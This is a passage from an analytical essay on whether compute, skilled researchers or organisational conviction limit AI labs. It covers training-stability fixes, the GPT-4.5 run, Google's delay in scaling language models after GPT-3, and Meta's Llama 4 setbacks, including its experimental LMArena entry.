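By 2025 a team could prevent many of these problems. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text) without a single spike. It used Muon, a training algorithm that lets a model learn more from the same data than the usual one does. In mid-sized tests with Muon, the scores that determine how strongly the model draws on one piece of text when processing another grew past 1,000, which could make training unstable. Moonshot's remedy, MuonClip, checks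 the largest score after each training step and, if it exceeds 100, shrinks the weights that produced it.

Meta had few loss spikes with Llama 3 and never had to intervene. It started with small batches and doubled their size twice during training, partly for stability. Google claims "considerable progress" on stability for Gemini 2.5 and credits it with part of the model's better performance, but doesn't describe its methods in that passage.

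A few lines of code that anybody can copy now handle the known causes of a crisis that kept engineers up at night in 2022. When the cause is unknown, someone still has to decide whether to stop the run. With 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an unnecessary pause costs $200,000 an hour, but ignoring a real problem may set the run back by weeks.

### The GPT-4.5 run

In April 2025, three people who trained GPT-4.5 discussed such decisions with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Alex Paino led the machine-learning side of the pre-training, Amin Tootoonchian was the chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam worked on data efficiency. The annotated quotations in *GPT 4.5* and the machine-made notes in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* contain transcription errors, so the speakers' exact words are uncertain.

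OpenAI started the project about two years before the conversation, knowing that a big new cluster was coming. The team prepared for about a year and still launched the run with unresolved problems, because fixing them all first would have delayed it unreasonably. At first the run progressed so slowly that the estimated time to completion was, "let's say, two years". The engineers fixed faults and improved the software while the model trained, until the estimate became, as one of them put it, "something tangible".

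They watched the loss curves constantly, and one of them compared reading the noisy signals to reading tea leaves. Another said that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine probably about half the time, and that a lower figure would mean they weren't looking closely enough.

One fault caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, so OpenAI's team could easily have dismissed it as a hardware problem. The team also had several other unexplained symptoms, and its members listed possible causes and voted on which was most likely. The actual cause, which got the fewest votes, was a mistake in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source library that most of the field uses. Correcting it removed all the symptoms. OpenAI had run into the mistake because it used its own code for most operations and fell back on PyTorch for rare cases, where it ran code that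 few other users ever run.

The story shows persistence more than insight, since the experts' collective guess was wrong. But someone still had to believe that an error in one step out of a thousand was worth pursuing, and then read through code that nobody suspected.

Other bugs don't cause a crash. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini and a co-inventor of the transformer, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that many faults lower a model's quality so little that nobody notices them. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, explained that neural networks tolerate noise so well that they learn to work around people's setup mistakes. A laboratory could release a mediocre model and never find the mistake that made it worse. Extra chips don't help the laboratory find the mistake, and they may make it even harder to notice by improving the model anyway.

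### Choosing a design from small runs

The GPT-4.5 team prepared for a year and spent most of that time deciding what to train. It ran what one member called "a number of very large de-risking runs", tests meant to find problems before the final run. It added new features in a careful order and checked whether each still helped as the model grew. Even so, the team was surprised by how differently parts of the design scaled.

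A change can also work on its own but fail when combined with others. When Dwarkesh Patel asked how often improvements don't combine well, Shazeer said it happens half the time. Dean gave the example that a change to how the model takes in video might interfere with a change to how training updates the parameters. Ten promising changes can form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in total. No laboratory can test them all at large scale, so someone has to guess which ones are worth a run.

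Researchers must also choose what to measure. The GPT-4.5 team judged its designs by how well a model predicted text it had never seen. If some of the test text has slipped into the training data, a design that memorises better looks more intelligent, and researchers may pick it for the wrong reason. One team member said OpenAI's internal code was still the best test because the company knew it had never been on the internet. If a laboratory uses the wrong test, doubling its experiments could just make it more confident in a bad choice.

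Choosing well in such cases takes research judgement, which is close to what Sholto Douglas called taste. Mistakes in these choices also waste the most compute. In the invented comparison of designs A and B above, the team that chose A would need more than three times the compute to catch up, a bigger loss than Meta's restart problem caused.

The conversation also makes it harder to say which resource was short. Altman said that OpenAI was no longer "compute-constrained" on the best models it could produce, and his colleagues explained that for some kinds of data they now had more compute than they could use well. Five months later, in September, Mark Chen called laboratories "somewhat compute bound". Both statements can be right, because the GPT-4.5 team was talking about pre-training, which was running short of good text, while reasoning models had given OpenAI a worthwhile new use for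 chips. In that case, the shortage of compute in September was partly the result of successful research.

### Yi Tay and what researchers carry with them

Research judgement is largely tacit knowledge, and so is much of the skill in running large jobs. Following somebody who took such knowledge to a company that had very little else can show how much it matters.

Yi Tay joined Google at the end of 2019 and spent his first years there working on transformer architecture. In *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, a 2024 interview with Latent Space, he says that taking the transformer apart so many times improved his intuition. During the quiet weeks of December 2021, he began a project called UL2 with the compute he had available. He once left it running for a month by accident. It became a 20-billion-parameter model, by his account the largest that Google had released openly. People inside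 the company noticed UL2, and Google made him one of the leaders of the modelling work on PaLM 2, its next flagship model.

Tay left in 2023 for Reka, a new company that raised $58 million that June. In a March 2024 essay about the experience, he wrote that some of the clusters he could rent had only minor problems, while others failed every few hours and were unusable. At Google, other people had dealt with these problems. Reka also couldn't afford a long, systematic series of experiments at increasing sizes. The team ran a few short tests and otherwise relied on instinct about which settings would work. Tay calls betting on a large run in this way a "Yolo run", after "you only live once".

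Reka released a mid-sized model in February 2024 and a larger one in April, which it presented as close to the best models of the time. If that is roughly correct, experienced researchers can replace many experiments with judgement. But the evidence is one founder's account of his own company, and teams whose judgement proved wrong seldom publish such accounts. Reka's models also never led the field.

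Tay's career also supports the compute explanation. He developed his judgement by running experiments on Google's chips, including one that lasted a month and would have been a serious expense for a university group. His interviewer called such work the most valuable on-the-job training in the world. Laboratories with a lot of compute train experts as well as models, so a shortage of chips today can become a shortage of skill in a few years. But having chips doesn't automatically produce skilled people, and Google also had to let a researcher use them for work that nobody had planned.

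### What the people cost

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI and his co-authors estimated how much of the cost of several well-known models went to staff in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). They estimated how much time the people credited on each model spent on it and valued that time at typical pay, including company shares. For compute, they included the cost of experiments as well as the final training run, and spread the price of the chips over their useful life.

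For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, research and development staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost. Gemini Ultra had the highest share, which the paper describes as unusually high for a frontier model. Energy accounted for only 2–6%, and hardware for nearly all the rest. The staff costs include company equity, and without it their share falls to 19–33%.

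Later spending suggests a lower share for staff. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Chen's laboratory had 500 people in 2025, which works out to $10 million of compute per person. For staff to make up even 29% of the combined cost of staff and compute, those 500 people would have to cost an average of about $4 million each a year. The comparison mixes two years and leaves out engineers in other departments, so the real share could be higher.

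Skilled people can matter a lot even if they are a small share of the cost. If a laboratory uses $5 billion of compute a year, a researcher whose decisions make it 1% more productive is worth $50 million a year. This may help explain the huge offers Meta made in its 2025 hiring campaign. But it is hard to tell in advance which researcher will make that difference, and an improvement that took the whole team may later look like the work of its most famous member.

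### Whether the advantage lasts

Knowledge spreads between AI laboratories through papers, open code and people who change jobs. This is evidence against skill being the limit, because laboratories that have it should then be able to keep it. Many of the details above come from reports that Google and Meta published. The paper on Meta's 100,000-chip system lists 23 authors, two of them employed by other companies, including Thinking Machines, a rival AI laboratory. DeepMind has also lost researchers to competitors.

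Groups with modest means have used this knowledge successfully. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open project that trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 chips and had hardware trouble almost every week. The team kept four spare servers to replace failed machines and saved 360 checkpoints so that it never lost much work. The Salamandra team used Nvidia's ready-made training framework. The team also notes in its report that complete logbooks like OPT's are rare, so they are a limited source of practical knowledge.

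Retraining an old model also takes far fewer people than training it the first time. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to Altman in Deciphr AI's notes. When he asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch, Paino estimated five to ten people, as reported in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. OpenAI had done something similar when it built GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's level, with far fewer people and much of the software from the GPT-4.5 project. Selsam added that just knowing somebody else has done a thing makes it immensely easier.

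This is strong evidence that last year's frontier models soon take less skill to reproduce. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer could reproduce one with ten people. Paino's five to ten people would be OpenAI staff, working with software that hundreds of colleagues had built and debugged. Much of what those colleagues knew is now in the code, and a newcomer has neither the code nor the people who know why it was written that way.

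Those who think that skill remains scarce answer that every larger run brings new failures. Tootoonchian said that OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 with the same software as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 needed more chips than one cluster held, so the team had to learn to train across several. The team could barely keep that system running, and he thought that the next tenfold increase would require better fault tolerance. Google's figures support this argument. Its chips were productive 97% of the time for Gemini 1.0 but 93% for Gemini 2.5, which ran at a larger scale, even though the newer system recovered from failures much faster.

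Old expertise also loses value when the hardware changes. Salpekar and colleagues report that faults in components attached through PCIe, a standard connection inside servers, were negligible in an earlier version of Meta's system but caused 18% of stops in the later version. For those stops, an engineer who relied on knowledge of Llama 3's failures would have checked the wrong components.

Even a published solution may be hard to copy. Google wrote that its fast recovery was relatively simple to implement because one central program already controlled all its chips. Meta's software worked differently, so its engineers had to design new methods for exchanging results between groups of chips and for letting a group rejoin. Meta may have begun before Google published, but the Gemini report wouldn't have spared it most of this work, because the report described only roughly what the solution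 did.

The argument from larger runs assumes that a laboratory reaches the frontier by making each run bigger, but GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. If progress comes from better data or more reinforcement learning, a laboratory may never meet the failures that appear at 200,000 chips. It will probably meet others, because chips are harder to keep busy in reinforcement learning. But those problems arise because the method is new, and they should become easier once other teams have solved them.

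Skill in running machines looks like a temporary limit. A lack of it can ruin one run or delay a laboratory by months, as Meta's 44% would have done, but then somebody turns the solution into software. Research judgement probably lasts longer as an advantage because it is harder to test. A laboratory can measure whether a restart takes 10 minutes or 3, but if it picks the second-best design, it may never learn what the best one would have achieved. Research judgement can also leave with the person who has it, and laboratories hope that automated researchers will eventually supply some of it. The evidence that it decides which laboratory leads is still mostly what successful researchers say about their own work.

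## The case that organisation and conviction are the limit

When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, Google had far more chips than OpenAI and still employed most of the inventors of the transformer, the design GPT-3 used. A shortage of compute or skill therefore doesn't easily explain why Google hadn't built such a model first. The remaining explanation is that its managers could not, or would not, commit enough chips and people to one large, risky project. Most of the evidence for this view comes from the two AI laboratories Google owned at the time.

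Google Brain began in 2011 inside Google's research division in California. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026; republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2026) describes DeepMind as the more top-down of the two, while Brain's researchers pursued "passion projects with minimal supervision". The laboratories worked in nearly opposite ways and neither built GPT-3, so an organisational explanation of why they didn't has to cover both.

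### Branwen's explanation

In an online discussion in mid-2020, someone asked why Google and DeepMind hadn't already trained a model like GPT-3 in secret. Branwen replied that, as far as he could tell, they had no such model because their leaders didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis. This is the idea that fairly simple neural networks develop general abilities if they are made large enough and trained on enough data.

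He thought Brain was too practical and short-term to spend heavily on this kind of speculation. It might build a very large model, but mainly when it expected to use the model in a product. His example was GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters, which Google could hope to use in Google Translate.

DeepMind was more ambitious, but in Branwen's account its leaders, Hassabis in particular, expected to build general intelligence module by module, with the human brain as a guide. Researchers would invent and tune each part separately, then assemble them at the end. Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays 57 Atari games, combined many separate techniques in this way. DeepMind used a lot of compute once it had shown that a design scaled, as with AlphaZero for board games and AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II. But it saw no need to stake everything on one uncertain idea, because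 it had secure funding from Google and believed that its many experts and private code would keep competitors away.

OpenAI had neither DeepMind's funding nor its staff. It bet that simple training methods would keep working as networks grew, and that each success would bring in money for a larger attempt. Branwen thought competitors could copy this approach fairly easily, since tens of millions of dollars for compute was little compared with what they spent on other projects. He thought they lacked the conviction to do so, which they couldn't buy.

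His account also suggests that some of OpenAI's apparent conviction may have been a sensible response to being behind. He wrote that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it would have been an also-ran anyway if the bet failed. A small laboratory with little to lose should prefer a risky plan with some chance of winning, while a well-funded leader has good reason to be careful.

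### Resources times fanaticism

A commenter doubted that belief mattered so much, because any company could see that bigger models were better. He pointed to Nvidia, which had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft, which had trained a 17-billion-parameter model, apparently to test its software. He expected such companies to keep scaling up, one paper at a time, and thought OpenAI's insight would put it ahead by a few years at most.

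Branwen answered that a few years are decisive for who gets there first. He noted that 86 days after the GPT-3 paper nobody had announced a new conventional model even as large as Microsoft's. (He left out GShard because a mixture-of-experts model like it uses only part of its network at a time.) He then proposed a rule for research that depends on scale:

resources × fanaticism < a constant

The commenter pointed out that the inequality seemed to be the wrong way round. Money and fanaticism both help a project to happen, so their product should have to exceed a threshold:

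resources × fanaticism > threshold

Suppose a company can train a model like GPT-3 only if its resources multiplied by its fanaticism come to at least 100 (all the numbers here are invented). OpenAI, with resources of 15 and fanaticism of 8, reaches 120 and trains the model. Google, with resources of 200 and fanaticism of 0.4, reaches only 80, although it has about 13 times the resources. A company with no fanaticism at all never reaches the threshold, however much money it has.

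As chips get cheaper, people need less conviction to pay for an experiment. Branwen's example was AlexNet, the image-recognition network that in 2012 convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning. He argued that plenty of companies could have paid for such a network years earlier, but none believed in it enough, so it wasn't built until the hardware cost about $1,000.

The rule is a memorable summary of how money and belief depend on each other, but it explains less than it seems to, because nobody can measure a laboratory's fanaticism except by looking at what it does. If Google trained no large model one year and trained one the next, an observer would conclude that its fanaticism had been low and then risen. Testing the rule would require estimating a laboratory's fanaticism first and then predicting what it will do.

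### A test of money without conviction

In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (late July 2020), Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, made a prediction that comes close to such a test. He used "overhang" for a situation in which people could already have built transformative AI but haven't, because nobody has realised it is possible. He thought GPT-3 would make them realise it. Google, Facebook and similar companies could easily afford much larger models, so he expected projects 100 times the size of GPT-3, "with timelines measured in months".

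Nine months later another reader pointed out that no company had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed that reality had fallen far short of his fears and called his post rather shrill. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but now thought a hundredfold increase in that time very unlikely. He wrote that he had wrongly assumed other people had reacted to GPT-3 as strongly as he had. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still thought companies could pay for far larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than he had expected.

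Alphabet could certainly have afforded a training run 100 times the size of GPT-3's in 2020. Such a run takes about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's best chip that year, the A100, has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation the run would have needed about 32,000 of them for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, this would have cost about $140 million, well under 1% of Alphabet's capital spending that year.

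But even a company that agreed with Jones could not have met his deadline, because buying and housing so many chips takes more than a few months. Its engineers would also have had to learn to run a job of that size, and a participant in the discussion warned that connecting 500,000 chips was an entirely different problem from connecting 500. The first nine months are therefore weak evidence about companies' conviction.

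A comparison two years after GPT-3 is fairer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, and outside estimates put its training compute at very roughly 70 times GPT-3's. Google's largest published run by then, for PaLM, used about 8 times as much compute as GPT-3's. Google could have afforded the larger run at least as easily as OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. This fits the view that money without conviction achieves little, but it doesn't show why Google spent less. Its managers may have considered a much larger model and decided it wasn't worth the price.

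### The chips that went to Meena

Google used compute on language before GPT-3. In January 2020 its Brain team presented Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*).

Human judges marked whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the team averaged the two percentages. Meena scored 79%, against 86% for people and 56% for the best rival chatbot. The team also compared many versions of the model, and those that predicted text better nearly always conversed better. They suggested that further improvements in prediction might bring the score up to the human level. So four months before GPT-3, Brain researchers had published an argument that a larger and better language model would converse better.

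They had also received a lot of hardware. Meena trained for 30 days on a full pod of 1,024 TPUs and processed about 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 2.6 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

This is half of GPT-3's training compute. The true figure may be closer to a quarter, because about half the tokens were earlier turns of the conversation, which passed through only a small part of the network.

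In their SemiAnalysis article *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Patel and Nishball (2023) claim instead that GPT-3 took more than 4,000 times as much compute as Meena. They seem to have multiplied the ratio of the models' sizes by a ratio of the amounts of text, without accounting for the fact that Meena went through its training text 164 times.

With the number of operations it used to train Meena, Google could have trained a model of at least 40 billion parameters on as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3. The Meena team instead chose a model that filled the memory of a single processor core, and gave every core its own copy. They would have had to split a larger model across chips, which other Google researchers had already done in 2019 for T5, a model with 11 billion parameters. Google therefore had most of what it needed to train a much larger model.

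According to Patel and Nishball, the senior Google researcher Noam Shazeer wrote an internal memo called "MEENA Eats The World", in which he predicted that language models would enter many parts of people's lives and take up most of the world's computing. They report that key decision makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it. They don't name a source for this, and they wrote after ChatGPT had proved Shazeer right. If the story is true, at least one senior researcher at Google had a conviction that the managers who could have acted on it didn't share.

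### The Brain Credit Marketplace

David Luan offers an explanation of why a researcher like Shazeer couldn't simply go ahead. Luan was roughly the thirtieth person to join OpenAI and led engineering there while it scaled up GPT-3. For about a year after that, he led Google's work on large language models and helped lead Brain. He then co-founded Adept, which builds AI agents.

In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 interview, Luan recalls waking up stressed every day during the work on GPT-3. Google had the compute and the inventors of the underlying technology, and Shazeer had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model. Luan assumed OpenAI was duplicating work that Shazeer would finish first.

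After moving to Google, Luan concluded that its researchers had never been able to gather enough chips in one place. Brain distributed compute through what he calls the Brain Credit Marketplace, which gave each researcher credits to buy time on chips at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to convince 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. Bloomberg also reports that Brain's researchers each received credits to buy chips.

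Suppose a researcher needs the consent of 19 particular colleagues, and each of them independently agrees with a probability of 0.8. The chance that all of them agree is

0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.014

or 1.4%. To have an even chance, the researcher would need each colleague to agree with a probability of more than 96%.

This illustration probably overstates the obstacle, because no single seller in a market has a veto. If the researcher can ask 30 people and needs any 19 of them to agree, the chance of success is 99% when each agrees with a probability of 0.8, and 10% when the probability is 0.5. Whether Brain could run a giant job therefore depended on how many people a researcher could ask and how willing they were to give up their work.

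Researchers had little reason to combine their credits. A researcher who gives up credits for several months probably has no paper to show for them, while most of the fame goes to whoever leads the big project. Researchers also can't see the benefit of combining credits in their own experiments. On the GPT-3 scaling line, one run with 20 people's compute ends with a loss 13% lower than a run with one person's share.

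Scaling up an existing design also offered little of the novelty that research careers depend on. Luan helped write the paper on GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. He remembers that the paper described the model in about a paragraph, because it was a standard transformer, and that he expected established researchers to hate the paper for having no new idea. At a laboratory where people choose their own projects, few will choose one they expect their peers to dismiss.

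OpenAI allocated compute centrally. Luan compares a research leader's job to managing a portfolio. The leader persuades very good people to gather around a few ideas, moves resources to the ideas that start working, and closes down some of the others. OpenAI chose the scientific results it wanted and pursued them whether or not the methods were new, though it left some room for researchers' own projects. Luan thinks Google should have given Shazeer half its TPUs, and that if it had, "they would have destroyed us".

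A laboratory that allocates compute centrally can train a huge model, but it may leave too little for the next unpopular idea. If its leaders choose badly, everyone's compute goes to the wrong project. Tom McGrath, a researcher who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that people at top laboratories work on language models partly for the compute and the promotions, and partly because they won't get chips otherwise. The transformer came from Google, where researchers had more freedom.

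Luan's account explains less about Google than the interview's title suggests. DeepMind was already more top-down than Brain and didn't build GPT-3 either, so something else must have held it back, perhaps the belief in separate modules that Branwen described. Even at Brain, the Meena team used a full pod for a month despite the marketplace.

There are also reasons to be careful with Luan's account. He worked at OpenAI during the race he describes and saw Google's marketplace from the inside only later, so he is applying what he saw there to earlier years. His account also makes the way he and his colleagues ran OpenAI look good. In 2024 he was running a young company that competed with much larger ones for customers and staff, and in the same interview he predicted that companies like his would beat the current leaders as OpenAI had beaten Google. On the other hand, few people have held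 senior positions at both companies, and he says that the team at Google fought valiantly and was held back by the system.

### Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM

Branwen had written that OpenAI's rivals were too set in their ways to admit their mistake and try to overtake it before it was too late. At DeepMind this was out of date within about four months. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, describe Gopher, a conventional transformer with 280 billion parameters, which DeepMind trained in November and December 2020. The run took 920 hours on 4,096 TPUs. It used 1.6 times GPT-3's training compute, because both models saw 300 billion tokens and Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters. (Rae and colleagues report a total twice as large as GPT-3's, but this includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory.)

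DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021. Two more large models soon followed, Chinchilla from DeepMind in March 2022 and PaLM from Google's own researchers in April.

| Model | Laboratory | Published | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google Brain | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | About 10 trillion, with repeats | 0.25–0.5 |
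| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 (trained in late 2020) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.9 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 8 |

The last column uses the rule of six operations per parameter and token. It counts only the calculations that training strictly requires.

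For a year, outsiders who judged DeepMind by its publications would have thought it was ignoring GPT-3. Some of the evidence for Google's lack of conviction relies on publications in the same way. Jones's critic, writing about nine months after the forecast, could not have known that DeepMind had already trained a model larger than GPT-3, though nowhere near 100 times larger.

Gopher's timing nevertheless supports part of the organisational explanation. DeepMind began training it less than six months after the GPT-3 paper appeared. That is too little time to build a data centre, hire a large team and write all the software from scratch, so DeepMind must already have had most of the chips and skills. Unless it had planned the project before GPT-3, the main change in 2020 was its leaders' decision to use them for a large language model. The Gopher paper has 80 authors, including Hassabis, which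 suggests that the laboratory treated the project as a priority.

Gopher's final run was also fairly cheap, costing about $7.5 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Branwen may still have been right that DeepMind would never risk everything on one idea, because the laboratory could match GPT-3 without risking very much.

Brain had also been building larger models, using mixture of experts. Rae and colleagues mention models of this kind that reached trillions of parameters on modest compute budgets. Shazeer worked on one of them, the Switch Transformer, which reached his trillion parameters with far less compute than a conventional model of that size would need. Branwen later called this line of work a distraction. Since mixture of experts has become a standard way to save compute, it may look more like a good idea that Google pursued before it was ready to pay for a really large run.

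Belief in scale got the Gopher run started, but DeepMind needed careful research to learn how to use its compute well. It had followed OpenAI's faulty rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, clearly outperformed it with about the same compute. Rae and colleagues also discovered that many of Gopher's parameters hadn't changed for long stretches of training because the number format used to store them was too coarse.

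By 2022 Branwen had changed his view. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written for GPT-3's second anniversary, he said that DeepMind and Brain were now prioritising scaling, and listed Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and LaMDA among the results. In another comment he wrote that DeepMind had come round fairly quickly and Brain perhaps more slowly. He now thought the bigger obstacle was that neither seemed able to release products to the public, and that researchers kept leaving for start-ups where they could.

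This is a reasonable response to new evidence, but it changes the explanation from disbelief in scaling to failure to release products. Both count as organisational problems, and an explanation that can switch between them is hard to refute. The two claims need separate evidence, because a laboratory that can't release products may still train the best model in the world.

### Caution, search and hindsight

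Google may have been reluctant to release models out of caution rather than weak conviction. A company that billions of people use has more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot insults them. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 but hadn't opened it to general use when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), a paper from Facebook, mentions that Google had released neither the Meena model nor the set of test conversations from the Meena paper. Rae and colleagues wrote in the summary they published with Gopher that DeepMind would not make that model public. They also found that larger models were more likely to continue a toxic text in a toxic way.

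Caution about releasing models explains well why Google looked further behind than it was. It doesn't explain why Google had no model like GPT-3 before Gopher, since a company can train a model in private, as DeepMind did with Gopher. But deciding whether to train a model and whether to release it are connected, because managers who never expect to release a model have less reason to pay for it.

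In 2022 Branwen predicted that this caution would last, and that the giants would be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. In a later note he calls this his most important wrong prediction, and says the success of ChatGPT panicked the giants into releasing their models. Google then merged its two laboratories in 2023. If one competitor's product could change the policy so quickly, the caution was probably a judgement that the risks outweighed the benefits, and ChatGPT made the benefits look much greater.

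Google also had its main business to protect. It earns most of its money from advertisements, many of them next to search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for them. In 2023 Patel and Nishball still wondered whether Google would dare to release its models without weakening them or harming its existing business. Some participants in the 2020 discussion struggled to see what Google would do with GPT-3 besides improve its search and advertising systems. If this explanation is right, Google's managers held back because they had less to gain than OpenAI, not because they lacked courage.

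One participant answered that somebody who saw a 30% chance that scaling wouldn't pay off should still spend a billion dollars on it, because the other 70% was a chance at a technology worth a trillion. Even a 1% chance of a trillion dollars would be worth $10 billion, ten times the price of the bet. But this assumes that the managers could have known how much the technology would be worth, and they must have heard similar promises for many other projects.

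Hindsight makes it easy to judge people who doubted the scaling hypothesis unfairly. Branwen described it as a fringe theory that surprisingly turned out to be correct. He asked whether everybody else had been wrong for good reasons, like the ancient Greeks who rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. If large models had stopped improving after GPT-2, people might now praise Google's credit market for protecting a variety of ideas and call OpenAI reckless.

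OpenAI made a large bet that didn't lead where it hoped. When Luan joined, the company was working hard on a system that learned the video game Dota 2 through reinforcement learning. He now calls learning from nothing a terrible route to general intelligence, because the system has to rediscover what people already know. OpenAI changed direction when language models began to work. Luan says that he and his colleagues had conviction about scale early on, but that they needed results to see clearly which direction to take. OpenAI therefore succeeded partly by noticing the proof early and moving resources towards it, although people use it as an example of the value of believing before there is proof.

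The ability to redirect a laboratory's compute is closer to organisational capacity than to conviction. Brain's researchers also noticed that better prediction gave better conversation, as the Meena paper reported, but no one at Brain seems to have had both the authority and the wish to move half the laboratory's chips. DeepMind's leaders had the authority, and they used it within months of GPT-3 changing their minds.

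A delay of this kind can leave a laboratory behind in knowledge as well as time. Luan says that much of the knowledge that distinguishes large training programmes comes only from working at the largest scale, and that laboratories don't publish a lot of it. OpenAI had started collecting that knowledge before DeepMind trained Gopher. So what later looked like a shortage of skill at Google may have resulted partly from a decision in 2018 or 2019 about how to use the chips.

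## Whether money and chips can buy a place at the frontier

Rich companies have tried several times to reach the frontier from a weak start or from nothing, and the three explanations predict different results. If compute is the limit, a newcomer should catch up soon after its model team has as many chips as the leaders' teams. If skilled people are the limit, a company should gain little from a new cluster until it hires researchers who have done such work elsewhere. If organisation is the limit, having both the chips and the researchers should not be enough unless somebody can choose one plan and make everyone follow it.

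Meta and xAI are the best test cases. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls xAI, and both wanted a frontier model enough to spend tens of billions of dollars on it. A lack of conviction at the top may have held Google back in 2020, but it explains little about how Meta and xAI have done.

Epoch AI has estimated the compute that each large laboratory used at the end of 2024 as well as 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

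| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 5.7 times |
| Meta | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.0 times |
| xAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 3.1 times |

Epoch AI's estimate for xAI at the end of 2025 is slightly higher in its documentation than in its September article, which gives 0.62 million. The estimates for Meta are rough, ranging from 0.12 to 0.48 million for 2024. Meta also uses AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, and it doesn't disclose how many it uses for this. However, by the central estimates, Meta and xAI both began 2025 with about as much compute as Anthropic.

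### The failure of Llama 4

Meta had been near the frontier before. Its largest Llama 3 model used about twice as much training compute as GPT-4, and in July 2024 it was the best model anyone could download. By the end of that year Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for the next generation of Llama.

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in two sizes, Scout and Maverick. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, claimed in the announcement that Maverick beat GPT-4o on a broad range of tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also said that a much larger model, Behemoth, was still in training and already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests.

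Maverick went straight to second place on LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble*, researchers then noticed that Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the one it released. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Meta had planned to present Behemoth that April. According to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*, it moved the date to June and then to "fall or later" because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team. Meta planned to spend about $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects that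 year. It never released Behemoth, and Lockwood concludes in *Llama 4* that the company abandoned the model because it performed poorly.

He also gives the size of the run. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token, and Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens with 32,000 chips:

6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 40% utilisation, 32,000 H100s need about 47 days for this, and the full cluster of 100,000 would need about 15. Meta's engineers may have needed the other chips for experiments, but a shortage of hardware for the final run can't have been the main problem.

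*Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It attributes the problems to poor data, weak leadership and two design choices.

One of the design choices was chunked attention. A standard transformer compares every token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Chunked attention cuts the text into fixed blocks and compares tokens only within each block. For example, splitting a text of 32,000 tokens into blocks of 8,000 would cut the work to a quarter. But at the start of each block the model can't use anything that came earlier, except in a few layers that still cover the whole text. A model that reasons at length in writing crosses many of these boundaries. Patel and colleagues think that Meta missed the problem partly because it had no proper tests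 for long texts.

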